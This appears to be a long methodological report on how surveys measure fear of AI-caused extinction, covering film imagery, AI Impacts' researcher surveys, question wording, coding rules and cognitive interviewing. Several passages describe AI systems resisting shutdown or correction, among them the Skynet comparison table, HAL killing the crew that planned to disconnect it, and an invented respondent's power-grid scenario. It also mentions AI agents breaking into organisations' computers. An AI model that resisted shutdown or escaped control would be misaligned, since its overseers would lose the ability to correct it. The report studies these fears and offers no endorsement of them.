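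FrameWorks Institute's *Methods Supplement Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes a pilot survey in which 250 people defined AI in their own words. Their definitions had four themes: AI mimics human intelligence, humans create it, it is computation, and it is a "sentient, autonomous entity". The institute doesn't say how many people gave each. Its most recent publications on AI are from 2026, but the research is older. It tested its messages in interviews, focus groups and surveys between 2022 and 2024, so these studies can't show whether people's idea of AI changed after the break-ins of July 2026.

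### Whether science fiction changes the answers

Films may not affect what people tell a pollster, even if they come to mind. The best test of this concerns autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. Campaigners for a ban call them "killer robots", and supporters of the weapons have accused the campaigners of using films to scare the public. Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, published an experiment on the question in 2018 and summarised it on Good Authority, a political science website.

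Young and Carpenter asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which of a list of popular films and series they had seen, several of them about killer robots. Half answered this before the questions about autonomous weapons, so that they would have films on their minds, and the other half answered it afterwards. The researchers also tested whether people were more hostile to the weapons when the questions called them "killer robots".

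Neither the label nor the reminder of films made a significant difference overall. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons, especially if they had answered the film questions first, but this held only for the most devoted fans. Few people mentioned science fiction when explaining their views in their own words. Young and Carpenter concluded that most Americans disliked the weapons for their own reasons, such as moral objections to letting machines decide whom to kill.

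The result for the label agrees with Carpenter's earlier finding that people were no more likely to support the campaign for a ban when a survey used its name, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, than when it described the campaign neutrally. Other kinds of context do change people's answers. Duck of Minerva's *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (2016), a blog post by a researcher who built on Carpenter's work, reports that support for autonomous weapons rises when a survey presents them as more necessary.

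The finding about fans is harder to interpret because films may have made them suspicious of machines, or people who are already suspicious of machines may enjoy such films more. Young and Carpenter couldn't control how much science fiction people had watched, but they did control the order of the questions. The stronger reaction among reminded fans is therefore better evidence that films had an effect, though a difference that appears only in a small part of a sample is more likely to be due to chance.

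The experiment could also have missed a modest effect on everyone else. With about 500 people in each half, the margin of error on the difference between the halves is roughly six points for a yes-or-no question. The half who answered the film questions last had also mostly seen films about AI at some point. Kelley and colleagues cite a 2016 CBS News survey in which only 19% of respondents had seen none of several such films, including *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*. Young and Carpenter could therefore test the effect of having just thought about these films, but not the effect of having grown up with them.

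Their result applies only partly to extinction questions. In a question about autonomous weapons, the machine's purpose is clear, and people don't need a film to imagine how it could kill. An extinction question leaves out the mechanism, so people have more reason to borrow one from a film, much as respondents asked about the Monetary Control Bill took their cue from neighbouring questions. Films might therefore influence answers about extinction more than answers about weapons. However, people can oppose a weapon without embarrassment, while someone just reminded of *The Terminator* may feel embarrassed to say that AI will wipe out humanity, so a reminder of films could lower the reported share who expect extinction.

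Pollsters have sometimes mentioned films in the question. IBTimes UK's *Rise of the Terminator* covered a poll in which 2,000 British adults read that films and TV series "portray intelligent robots who malfunction and kill humans" and then said how far away they thought this technology was. Of these, 45% called the scenario likely and 17% very likely, which the article reported as a total of 62%. We therefore know roughly what respondents pictured, but not whether a similar share would have said the same about AI without the robots.

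A pollster could cheaply test whether films affect people's answers by randomly reminding half of a large sample of a few films about AI before asking an extinction question, then asking everyone what they had pictured. No such experiment appears to exist. The closest evidence comes from Kelley and colleagues' 2018 pilot survey of 1,300 Americans, which had one version with a definition of AI and one without. Answers to the later questions were similar in both. This suggests that people's general attitudes to AI don't depend much on having an exact idea of it, but people given a sober definition could still draw on films when they imagine what AI might do next.

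### What the film adds to the misaligned agent

People who write about public opinion often treat the picture of AI from films as a mistake. *AI narratives*, from the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, makes a version of this point, attributing the common idea of AI as a superhuman intelligence with a body to hundreds of years of stories. Cave and colleagues call robots a less accurate description of AI because many robots aren't intelligent and AI doesn't need a body. They worry that people will think about robots with guns instead of biased software.

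But the plot of the *Terminator* films overlaps a good deal with the danger that many AI researchers describe.

| | The *Terminator* films | A misaligned agent |
|---|---|---|
| What goes wrong | A military computer, Skynet, turns on the people who built it | A system pursues goals its makers did not intend |
| Why people can't stop it | It attacks when its operators try to shut it down | It resists being corrected or switched off |
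| How it can do harm | The military has connected it to nuclear weapons | It uses whatever access people give it or it manages to gain |
| Body | Humanoid robots hunt the survivors of the nuclear war | Not needed |
| Consciousness | Skynet suddenly becomes self-aware | Not needed, and its abilities may grow gradually |
| Hatred | Many people remember the machines as hating humans | Not needed |

In the Terminator films, Skynet attacks because it decides that people are a threat to it, not out of hatred. This is close to the reason experts give for why an AI system might resist being switched off. Skynet's missiles also kill most of humanity before the robots arrive, so even in the films the deadliest machine is a computer without a body.

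HAL, the ship's computer in *2001*, is closer still to the experts' scenario. It has no body apart from the spacecraft, speaks calmly, and kills astronauts who plan to disconnect it because it believes they would endanger the mission. Unlike Skynet, it kills only a crew, but a person who imagines HAL in charge of much more has understood most of what researchers mean by a misaligned agent.

Respondents don't necessarily remember the plots in this detail. Yam said she hadn't seen *2001* but knew it was about a supercomputer gone wrong. The columnist in The Independent summed up the *Terminator* films as computers becoming conscious and then coming for us. Ron Theusch, the truck driver interviewed about the October 2026 poll, remembered that robots came back and killed everybody. These two summaries of *Terminator* include consciousness and robots but leave out the attempt to shut Skynet down,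 which matters most to an AI researcher.

Imagery from films makes someone's answer to an extinction question misleading if she would answer differently without it. Suppose a woman is very concerned about AI ending the human race and imagines metal soldiers. If she would be just as concerned after learning that the AI might have no body and would use computer viruses or biological weapons, then the soldiers are only an illustration, and it is fair to count her among people who fear misaligned AI. If she would then relax, her concern was about robots. Film imagery can also lead people to understate their concern. One respondent, who asked Rethink Priorities how an AI without a body could kill everyone, might have been more worried with a less cinematic picture.

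Some evidence suggests that a machine becoming conscious is an essential part of what some people picture. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes focus groups and interviews in which some participants argued that AI thinks on its own and could one day take over. Researchers then told them that AI is a computer program for finding patterns in data and "isn't aware or conscious like humans are". This seemed to reassure them, and they began to talk about AI as a technology that humans can control. If they had feared any system that pursues its goals against people's wishes, hearing that AI isn't conscious should not have reassured them much.

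Participants didn't necessarily have a good reason to feel reassured, since a system can pursue a goal without being conscious. The message corrected a mistaken belief but also removed a worry that may have been partly justified. FrameWorks wanted this result because it was looking for ways to shift the conversation from AI takeover to bias and regulation. It doesn't report how many participants changed their minds or how long the effect lasted.

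The message may have worked for reasons unrelated to consciousness. In the pilot survey, the institute compared five definitions, and two did best at drawing people's attention away from AI as a sentient being. One said that AI has no awareness or consciousness, while the other only called AI a computer process for finding patterns in data. Calling AI a computer process may be reassuring in itself, because people think of ordinary computer processes as things somebody controls.

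Other people seem to fear losing control of AI without thinking about consciousness. *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (2025) collected the fears of 330 Americans, chosen to match the population on age, sex, ethnicity and political views, and counted 49 mentions of AI becoming uncontrollable, 19 of AI gaining consciousness and 144 of fewer jobs. Most mentions of uncontrollable AI must have come without a mention of consciousness, even if everyone who feared conscious AI also feared uncontrollable AI. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) describes experimental research that treats autonomy and sentience as different ideas people have about AI. The *Terminator* films combine the two, which may be why people who know AI mainly from films find them hard to separate.

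Whether people picture robots or consciousness matters more when they say what they want done about AI. Someone who expects robot soldiers may support a ban on arming robots but see no reason to restrict a company training a chatbot. Someone who expects AI to suddenly become conscious may want researchers to watch for signs of consciousness and feel safe until they find any. Both would give the same answer to a question about extinction as someone who fears that a system with no body or consciousness could escape its makers' control.

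### An answer that fits two categories

A Brazilian respondent to Kelley and colleagues' survey wrote that AI was already helping in several important areas, but that there was always the fear "that one of these AIs will become too autonomous and turn against us". A researcher could classify this answer as describing either a film robot or a misaligned agent.

The respondent may be picturing a misaligned agent, since they name no film or robot. "These AIs" seems to refer to systems already at work in important areas. "Too autonomous" suggests a system that acts without instructions, and "turn against us" suggests that it does so against people's interests. The respondent mentions neither hatred nor consciousness. They also don't say that the system resists correction, but hardly anyone would include that in a sentence about their feelings.

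A coder could just as reasonably decide that the answer draws on films. "There is always that fear" sounds like someone recalling a familiar story, and a machine that helps people until it turns on them is the standard film plot. The respondent doesn't explain why an AI that became more autonomous would turn against anyone, a step that films take for granted but a researcher would have to argue for. The respondent also wrote in Portuguese, so the English wording that decides between the two readings is partly the translator's.

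If a respondent describes AI turning against humans and adds "like in *The Terminator*", most coders would choose the film robots category, although the idea is the same without the film. The total for each category can therefore depend on a coding rule that readers never see. In an invented survey with 1,500 written answers, 60 describe AI turning against humans without naming a film, 30 describe the same thing and name one, and 20 give only a film's title. The film category would have 50 answers if coders included those 30, and 20 if they didn't.

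| Coding rule | Film robots | Misaligned agent |
|---|---|---|
| Any mention of a film counts as film robots | 50 (3.3%) | 60 (4.0%) |
| A description of AI turning against humans counts as a misaligned agent | 20 (1.3%) | 90 (6.0%) |

The two pictures are about equally common under one rule, but the misaligned agent is more than four times as common under the other. Researchers could instead allow both codes on one answer, as Kelley and colleagues did, and publish how often they occur together, which would at least show that 30 people gave both.

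The 20 answers that give only a film title would still be hard to interpret. Someone who wrote "Terminator" may have meant the argument that an AI system would resist being switched off, or a man with a metal skeleton, and some people will have typed it as a joke. Asking where the idea came from wouldn't settle what they meant, because many people probably first heard from a film that a computer might resist being turned off, and they may now believe it for better reasons.

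## Asking AI researchers and the public for a probability of extinction

Some pollsters ask for a probability instead of a level of concern. A percentage reflects only how likely people think extinction is, while YouGov's "concerned" can also reflect how bad they think it would be. But people have to come up with a number they have probably never worked out. The wording and format of the question change AI researchers' answers too, even though they ought to find it easier than most people because they know the technology and work with probabilities.

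### Three versions of one question

In October 2023, AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, California, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that each researcher received one of three questions, chosen at random. The general question asked how likely it was that "future AI advances" would lead to human extinction, or to a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The control question replaced "future AI advances" with "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The 100-year question was the general question limited to the next 100 years.

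The median in the table is the middle answer when the answers are sorted from lowest to highest. The shares in the last column come from the journal version of the paper by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, published in October 2025.

| Question | Researchers | Mean | Median | Answered 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% | 47% |
| Control | 661 | 19.4% | 10% | 51% |
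| 100-year | 655 | 14.4% | 5% | 41% |

The question about losing control of AI has the highest median, even though it is narrower than the general question. The general question also covers other routes to extinction, such as terrorists using AI to design a virus, so its probability should be at least as high. Similarly, more of YouGov's respondents were concerned about particular causes of extinction than about extinction itself.

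The two questions could have shown what researchers have in mind, because the control question comes close to describing a misaligned agent, while the general question adds misuse and everything else. Subtracting the control answer from the general answer should give the risk that researchers attribute to these additional causes, but here the result is negative.

Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, noticed the same pattern in the 2022 results. She suggested that it might arise only because different people answered each question and the median was close to the divide between 5% and 10%. People like round numbers, so few answer 7% or 8%. The median is therefore 5% when less than half the group answers 10% or more, and 10% when more than half does. In 2023 the share answering 10% or more was 47% for the general question and 51% for the control question. That difference of four percentage points,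 which could easily be chance, moved the median from 5% to 10%.

Grace's explanation fits the medians well but the means less well. The average answer to the control question was 3.2 points higher, and judging by the spread of the answers, a gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The average was also higher in 2022 (20.5% against 15.7%), although only about 150 people answered each question that year. So the wording probably pushed some researchers' answers up.

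One possible reason is that the phrase "human inability to control" AI describes how the disaster happens, which makes it easier to imagine. Some researchers may also have misread the question as asking how likely extinction would be if humans couldn't control AI. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 20% chance of losing control, and that half of those cases would end in extinction. She would answer 10% to the question AI Impacts meant to ask, but 50% if she misread it. A few answers based on the misreading would noticeably raise the mean.

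### When researchers have to share out 100%

Every researcher also received a fourth question, which asked them to assume that machines would one day be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers ("high-level machine intelligence"). They then had to divide 100% between five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

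The median for "extremely bad" was again 5%, but the mean was only 9%, lower than for the general question, even though the fourth question assumes very powerful AI and "extremely bad" could include outcomes short of extinction. The format is probably part of the reason. Researchers had to leave room for four other outcomes, two of them not bad at all and one of them wonderful, while the general question mentioned only the catastrophe.

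Wording made a much bigger difference to answers about timing. Researchers in 2023 gave machines an even chance of doing every task better than humans by 2047, but an even chance of being able to do every occupation by 2116. Since an occupation is made up of tasks, the two dates should be close. Grace and colleagues don't know why they are nearly 70 years apart. From testing the questions, they suspect that some people thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". Others may have estimated when employers would actually replace people, although they were told to consider only whether it was feasible.

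Researchers also made simple mistakes. In answers about when AI would reach various milestones, 196 of them gave lower probabilities for later dates, though anything that has happened by 2033 has also happened by 2043. Some wrote a year where the question asked for a number of years. Members of the public presumably make more of these mistakes than people who train AI systems for a living.

### Testing the questions, and objecting to them

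AI Impacts did more to check its wording than most pollsters do. Its *FAQ*, which Grace published in October 2025, describes a process close to cognitive interviewing, in which test respondents took the survey while saying aloud what they thought the questions meant and how they were working out their answers. The *FAQ* gives no examples of what they said about extinction. Such testing can remove a confusing phrase, but respondents may still picture different things.

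Grace lists this among the survey's main limitations, writing that it isn't entirely clear which "extremely bad outcomes" researchers have in mind. AI Impacts added "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" because it was interested in anything that amounts to the end of humanity, even if some people survive. Nobody can therefore tell how much of the 5% is for literal extinction, but newspapers reported that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. Some researchers mentioned other outcomes in their written comments, and Grace suspects that people think of different causes when they read "extinction" than when they read "disempowerment". A researcher who expects a few companies to run the world with AI might count that as disempowerment.

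Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports his objection that asking in this way promotes the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. He complained that some questions made researchers assume machines would one day outperform humans at everything, which not all of them believe. He also thought few respondents were doing a careful risk analysis, which he would have preferred to a question about how much to worry.

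Grace replied that it matters whether most AI researchers are concerned about existential risk, and that at least one survey should ask them. That is a good reason to ask, but the wording could still have raised the answers. Dietterich's complaint about the assumption applies only to the fourth question. The other three refer only to "future AI advances" or "future advanced AI systems", and their medians were just as high or higher, so the assumption can't have produced the 5%. His broader point is harder to dismiss. Anyone asked for the probability of a catastrophe may feel that zero is rash and write a small number to be safe.

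Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and regretted it. He objected that it asked about extinction without specifying a mechanism or what the AI could do. Members of the public face the same difficulty with YouGov's question. Researchers at least know several possible mechanisms, but they may not all have pictured the same one.

In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts also asked researchers how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems in 2043 would have each of 11 traits. Most (82%) thought it likely or very likely that some would find unexpected ways to achieve goals. They considered "take actions to attain power" the least likely trait, and the only one with a median below an even chance. A separate group read a summary of an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you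 ask for, not what you want", and 54% of them called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. Many researchers therefore take seriously the first half of the misaligned-agent scenario, in which a system pursues something its makers didn't intend, but are less sure about the second half, in which it seeks power.

### A median that doubled in a year

AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, the median answer to the general question rose from 5% to 10% and the mean rose from 16.2% to 18.3%. About one in ten invited researchers responded, and 1,580 remained in the analysis after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake.

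A report that researchers' estimate of the danger had doubled would be misleading. Across all three versions of the question, 51% answered 10% or more in 2024, and the same share in 2023 works out at about 47%. That rise of roughly four points took the share past half, which was enough to move the median. The median for the general question has now reached 10% too, so it may no longer differ from the control question's, but Portfolio doesn't give separate results for the control question.

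The new figures also come from answers that researchers gave more than 18 months before AI agents broke into real organisations' computers in July 2026. Portfolio adds that the survey probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, because those companies publish less than they used to. Some of their current and former employees have given much higher numbers. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about half. But he said so in a series of interviews by Palisade Research, a non-profit that found its interviewees through its own contacts and says they aren't representative.

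Surveys of other specialists have produced very different figures, partly because they asked about different things. Grace and colleagues summarise several, including one in which the Forecasting Research Institute questioned both experts and superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions. A more recent study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), asked 272 AI experts about catastrophes much smaller than extinction.

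| Who answered | What they judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | Median 0.38% |
| AI experts in the same study | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | Median 3% |
| Computational linguists, 2022 | AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century as bad as all-out nuclear war | 36% agreed |
| AI experts, late 2025 | Each of 24 AI risks causes, for example, over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses within five years | Above 10% for 18 of the risks |

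AI experts see a more than 10% chance of catastrophe from most AI risks by 2030, but a cyberattack that cost $100 billion and killed nobody would have counted as a catastrophe. A reader might take the word to mean the end of humanity.

### What worries researchers most

A survey by University College London seems at first to contradict AI Impacts' findings. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed 4,260 responses from people who had posted AI papers online. They asked an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Of the 3,718 people who wrote an answer, only 3%, or about 110, named existential risk.

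| Worry | Share of written answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Public understanding of AI | 5.4% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3% |

The researchers sorted the answers by hand and allowed up to three categories for each. They counted "alignment and control" separately from existential risk, so anyone who wrote about AI escaping human control without mentioning extinction may be in that category. But the category is broad. Their example is people making important decisions with AI without knowing whether it is aligned with human interests, which could happen in a hospital. Even if every answer in both categories was about a misaligned agent, those answers would make up at most 7% of the total.

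O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers see AI as a "normal technology" and mostly worry about how people use it. One respondent wrote that they weren't worried about a rogue AI like HAL or Skynet, but about people using much less intelligent AI for their own benefit.

The two surveys are compatible, because a person can give AI a 5% chance of ending humanity and still worry more about something else. A researcher who is almost certain that fake videos will damage elections, and thinks extinction is possible but unlikely, would write "fake videos" for University College London and "5%" for AI Impacts. She could name only one worry, so the 3% doesn't include her, and others among the remaining 97% may also think extinction is possible. AI Impacts' 5% also isn't evidence that researchers spend much time worrying about extinction.

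AI Impacts' results suggest that many researchers are like her. In the 2024 survey, 83% said that AI making it easy to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for powerful AI systems with the wrong goals and 43% for a catastrophe caused by badly set goals. Researchers in both surveys put misinformation well ahead of misaligned AI. But few raised misaligned AI themselves when asked for a single worry, while over four in ten called it a substantial or extreme concern when AI Impacts named it. There is a similar gap between Pew's written answers on job loss and Anthropic's list.

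Optimism about AI doesn't rule out a fear of extinction. In University College London's survey, 87% of researchers said that the benefits of AI equal or outweigh the risks. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 68% thought that good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones, yet nearly half of these optimists gave "extremely bad" outcomes at least a 5% chance.

The difference may also arise because people who fear extinction were more willing to answer AI Impacts' questions. AI Impacts tried to prevent this by paying respondents $50 and describing the topic only as the future of AI progress. It also looked separately at researchers who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median was also 5%, so the result doesn't depend on a committed minority. University College London paid respondents nothing, and about 4% of the people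 it invited gave usable responses, against 15% for AI Impacts. Its sample is therefore more open to this sort of bias, although nobody knows in which direction.

In 2023, 55% of the researchers AI Impacts surveyed said that concerns about future risks from AI were due almost entirely or to a large extent to misunderstandings of AI research. In University College London's survey, more respondents were most worried about non-experts misunderstanding AI than about existential risk. Some wrote that people wrongly think AI is evil in itself, as in a science-fiction film, or that current AI is intelligent. One respondent saw current AI as only "a fancy description of various statistical methods". Still, the researchers' own median estimate of the probability of extinction was 5%, so they can't all have thought that the fear of extinction was simply a mistake.

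### One in seven, or one in seven million

Members of the public give higher numbers than researchers. When Rethink Priorities asked Americans for the probability that AI would cause human extinction, the median was about 15%, but the most common answer was about 1%. Both figures can be right, because people who think extinction very unlikely nearly all write the same small number, while everyone else spreads out. Here are eleven invented answers, in per cent:

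1, 1, 1, 5, 10, 15, 20, 30, 50, 60, 80

The most common answer is 1%, the median is 15% and the mean is about 25%. A journalist could report any of the three as what the public thinks. A headline that gave only the median would leave out the most common view, that the chance is tiny.

Some of the higher answers may not be estimates at all. A person who has no idea might write 50% to mean that it could go either way. Answers of 1% are also doubtful, because most people asked for a percentage write a whole number, and the smallest one above zero is 1%. Someone who thinks extinction is about as likely as winning the lottery, but doesn't want to answer 0%, would have to write several zeros after the decimal point.

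The Forecasting Research Institute tested how much the question format matters in a 2023 study, which both Grace and colleagues and AI Impacts' FAQ describe. College graduates estimated the risk of AI causing an existential catastrophe in different formats. One group first saw the odds of some unlikely events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were lower than those in the other format by a factor of almost a million.

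If the same factor applied to Rethink Priorities' respondents, their median would fall from 15%, or about one in seven, which sounds like an emergency, to about one in seven million, which sounds negligible. This is only an illustration, since the two studies questioned different people, but it shows how far the headline number could move without anyone learning anything new about AI.

The institute changed two things at once, so the experiment can't show whether the examples or the "1 in X" format made the difference. The lower answers aren't necessarily better, either. Respondents who read about lightning may infer that the answer should be tiny, just as those who see an empty box followed by a percentage sign may infer that it should be between 1 and 100. Both groups are probably taking a number from the question because they didn't have one of their own.

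Grace doubts that the effect undermines the researchers' figures. She points out that someone who meant 0.0001% would round it to 0% or 1%, not 5%, and that she knows of only one study that found an effect this large. Researchers who have thought a lot about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also give probabilities similar to or slightly higher than those of researchers who haven't. She would expect them to give much lower ones if comparing AI with other rare disasters changed people's minds. These arguments are reasonable for AI researchers but less reassuring about the public, because many of the people who gave Rethink Priorities a probability had presumably never thought about the question.

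## Interviewing people about how they understood the question

AI Impacts had test respondents think aloud while they answered its questions for AI researchers. Nobody appears to have published anything similar for survey questions that ask the public about extinction or losing control of AI.

According to CDC's *Cognitive Interviewing*, US statistical agencies often use this method, and CDC's own centre for evaluating survey questions uses it more than any other. Health agencies tend to ask the same questions for years, so they have good reason to test them, but a polling company that wants a result while AI is in the news has much less time to test its questions.

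The closest published interviews about AI were done for other purposes. The FrameWorks Institute interviewed 25 Americans for two hours each to explore their ideas about AI in general. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes a study in which three chatbots surveyed 399 people about AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. The researchers mainly wanted to know how well chatbots can interview people, so they asked participants what talking to one was like.

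### Why survey researchers seldom check

Cibelli Hibben and de Jong recommend allowing about an hour for each cognitive interview and doing no more than three a day, because they also tire the interviewer. At that rate, one interviewer needs a week for 15 interviews and about five months for 320.

Hinck and colleagues argue that most researchers rely on rules for writing questions, such as using simple, concrete words, avoiding biasing ones and asking about one thing at a time, and then check whether the results look plausible. YouGov's extinction question is short, asks about one thing and gives plausible results, so it would pass most of these checks. But they wouldn't reveal if one person took "AI" to mean a chatbot and another took it to mean an armed robot.

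Hinck and colleagues propose having a specially tuned chatbot conduct the interviews. After people answer a survey question, the chatbot asks them what they thought it meant. Software searches the transcripts for different interpretations, and the researchers rewrite the question and repeat the test until people understand it as intended. The software is free to use. When Hinck and colleagues tested the method on some of the most common survey questions, they found "large disconnects" between what researchers meant and what respondents understood. A question about AI extinction is hardly one of the most common, but its wording is at least as open to misreading.

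In *Automated Cognitive Debriefing*, Hinck, Ilavarasan and colleagues (2024) asked 211 people whether they thought of themselves as Republicans, Democrats, independents or something else. Political scientists use this question to find out which party people identify with, but many respondents thought it was about their opinions (175 mentions) or things they had done, such as registering to vote (84 mentions). Others considered what the researchers would conclude about them when answering. One person could account for several mentions, so these figures don't give the share of respondents who misread the question.

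The researchers combined pattern-finding software with their own coding of the transcripts. This guards against the software producing interpretations that the transcripts don't support. But it can't show that people told the chatbot what they had been thinking when they chose an answer, because there is no record of those thoughts to compare with the transcripts.

Hinck and colleagues suggest rewriting a question if the test finds only a few readings and splitting it into several questions if it finds many. An extinction question would probably need splitting into separate questions about people using AI to kill everyone and about AI killing everyone against people's wishes.

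Simulating cognitive interviews with language models, the technology behind chatbots, would be cheaper than interviewing people. *LLMs for survey pretesting* (2026) describes a test of this approach on 20 questions with deliberate flaws. The best version found 75% of the flaws and raised few false alarms. Such a model might well notice that "the end of the human race" is ambiguous, but finding out how many people take it literally requires interviewing real people.

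### What people meant by force

Survey results can change a lot when people are asked what they meant, as an interview study about political violence shows. In May 2025 the research project CPOST found that 40% of Democrats agreed that "the use of force" was justified to remove President Trump from office, and the result was taken as evidence of growing support for political violence. *Support for Violence in the U.S.*, a researcher's online report, describes putting a very similar statement to 520 Americans on 12 September 2025. An AI interviewer then asked them four or five open questions, including what they thought "use of force" meant and what scenario they had in mind.

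This time 33% of Democrats agreed. Of those, 57% were thinking of legal means such as impeachment, and another 9% gave unclear answers. About 35% meant something illegal, but a fifth of these were thinking of what Trump might do in future, such as refusing to leave office after his second term. That left 17 people who seemed to favour violence in response to what he had already done, or about 8% of the 205 Democrats in the sample. Some of their answers were also ambiguous. One person found the wording too broad and ruled out killing Trump, but accepted "less extreme uses of force".

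The results are preliminary. A language model did most of the coding. The researcher read every interview and repeated the coding five times with similar results, but the model could have made the same mistakes each time. The researcher also concedes that people may have become more cautious when they had to spell out what they meant. A poll about AI could have the same problem, because someone who had pictured *The Terminator* might claim to have pictured something more respectable.

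The share of people worried about extinction needn't fall as much as this. People can give "force" an ordinary legal meaning, whereas few readings of "the end of the human race" are harmless. The share could also rise. The report breaks down only the interviews with people who agreed, but a test of an extinction question would also have to include people who weren't concerned. Rethink Priorities found people who rejected the danger because they were thinking of today's chatbots, and some of them might worry about a more capable system.

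### How interviewers affect the answers

Leading probes had a smaller effect in Conrad and colleagues' experiment than the "over five times" in their abstract. On average, respondents said yes to 39% of the unlikely readings when the interviewer named them, while people who heard open questions volunteered them 10% of the time, a ratio of about four to one. If we include answers that combined the unlikely reading with another, the figures are 45% and 23%, or about two to one.

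The effect also differed by education. When the interviewer named the unlikely reading, people without a bachelor's degree accepted it 53% of the time, against 31% for people with one. With open questions, the two groups differed little (21% against 26%). So if a pollster asked everyone "Were you thinking of killer robots?", people without degrees might seem more influenced by films when they were only more willing to agree.

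*AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* (Barari, Angbazo and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment at the research organisation NORC with 1,800 people. Chatbots that asked for more detail got fuller answers. They also sorted answers into categories during the conversation, which produced some false matches because respondents tended to agree with the chatbot. NORC's *Generative AI Can Enhance Survey Interviews* reports that people rated the survey slightly lower and were more likely to give up when a chatbot questioned them. On mobile phones, the answers were no better than in an ordinary survey.

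An AI interviewer is especially problematic for questions about AI. Someone who has just spent three minutes typing to a chatbot may say they had chatbots in mind when they answered the survey question, and someone else may feel rude telling a chatbot that machines will kill everyone. A researcher could measure these effects by randomly assigning half the sample to answer the same probes in plain text boxes.

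Even a perfect interview would show only what a person pictured on one occasion. King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, points out that when researchers repeat a question after people have forgotten answering it, roughly a quarter change their answer, even though nothing relevant has happened in between. A person could picture terrorists in one interview and a film in another, and neither answer would be wrong.

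### A worked test of YouGov's question

The following test is an illustration. Nobody has run it, and the two respondents are invented.

Each person first answers YouGov's extinction question in its original wording, with no other questions about AI before it. The interviewer then asks six questions, one at a time.

| Order | Probe | Why it comes here |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "What went through your mind as you answered? It's fine if nothing did." | Later probes could replace the original picture |
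| 2 | "In your own words, what was the question asking?" | It shows the general reading before the interviewer singles out any phrase |
| 3 | "How, if at all, did you imagine it happening?" | It asks for a scenario without offering one |
| 4 | "What did you take 'AI' to mean?" | It could make people think of particular products |
| 5 | "What did you take 'the end of the human race' to mean?" | It hints that there is more than one meaning |
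| 6 | "Why did you choose that answer and not another?" | It invites people to defend themselves |

The first probe is a variation on a prompt in the Duke Initiative on Survey Methodology's *Tipsheet Cognitive Interviews* (2024), and the second follows standard advice in the same tipsheet. If a reply is vague, the interviewer may repeat the person's words and ask what they meant, but may not introduce new words. For example, the interviewer may ask "You said it would take over. Take over what?" but not "Do you mean like in a film?"

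Coders record the parts of each respondent's picture separately, because sorting answers directly into the five pictures would repeat the problem with film robots and misaligned agents.

| What coders record | Codes |
|---|---|
| Who or what does the harm | People using AI as a tool; AI acting against people's wishes; neither; unclear |
| What happens to people | All or nearly all die; they survive but live worse; unclear |
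| Whether anyone could stop it | Yes; no; not mentioned |
| Films or robots | Mentioned; not mentioned |
| When a scenario first appears | Probe 1; probes 2–3; later; never |

The codes then determine the picture assigned to each answer. An answer counts as misuse if people do the harm, and as a misaligned agent if AI does it against people's wishes and nobody can stop it. If the person doesn't say whether anyone could stop it, coders mark the answer as a possible misaligned agent, so researchers can report the total with and without such cases. If people survive but live worse, and the cause is neither misuse nor a misaligned agent, the picture is job loss or social decline. Coders use "film robots" only when the person mentions a film or robot and nothing else. If the person never describes a scenario, coders record no picture.

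The first respondent, a retired nurse, said she was somewhat concerned. Her only thought was "it's going too fast". She took the question to be asking whether AI will take over. When asked how she imagined the takeover, she said it had already started, because there were no people left at her bank. By "AI" she meant "those chat things", and by the end of the human race she meant "us forgetting how to be human". She chose "somewhat" because she won't be around to see it.

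The second, an electrician, is very concerned. His first thought was "Terminator, obviously". He restated the question as whether AI will kill us all. He imagined somebody letting an AI run the power grid, rather than robots killing people. The AI works out that people might switch it off, and "by the time anyone notices, it's too late". He had in mind something much cleverer than the AI on his phone, and took the end of the human race to mean everyone dead. He chose "very" because he has children.

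| | Nurse | Electrician |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what does the harm | Neither: her bank has replaced its staff, which isn't an attack | AI acting against people's wishes |
| What happens to people | They survive but live worse | All die |
| Whether anyone could stop it | Not mentioned | No |
| Films or robots | Not mentioned | Mentioned |
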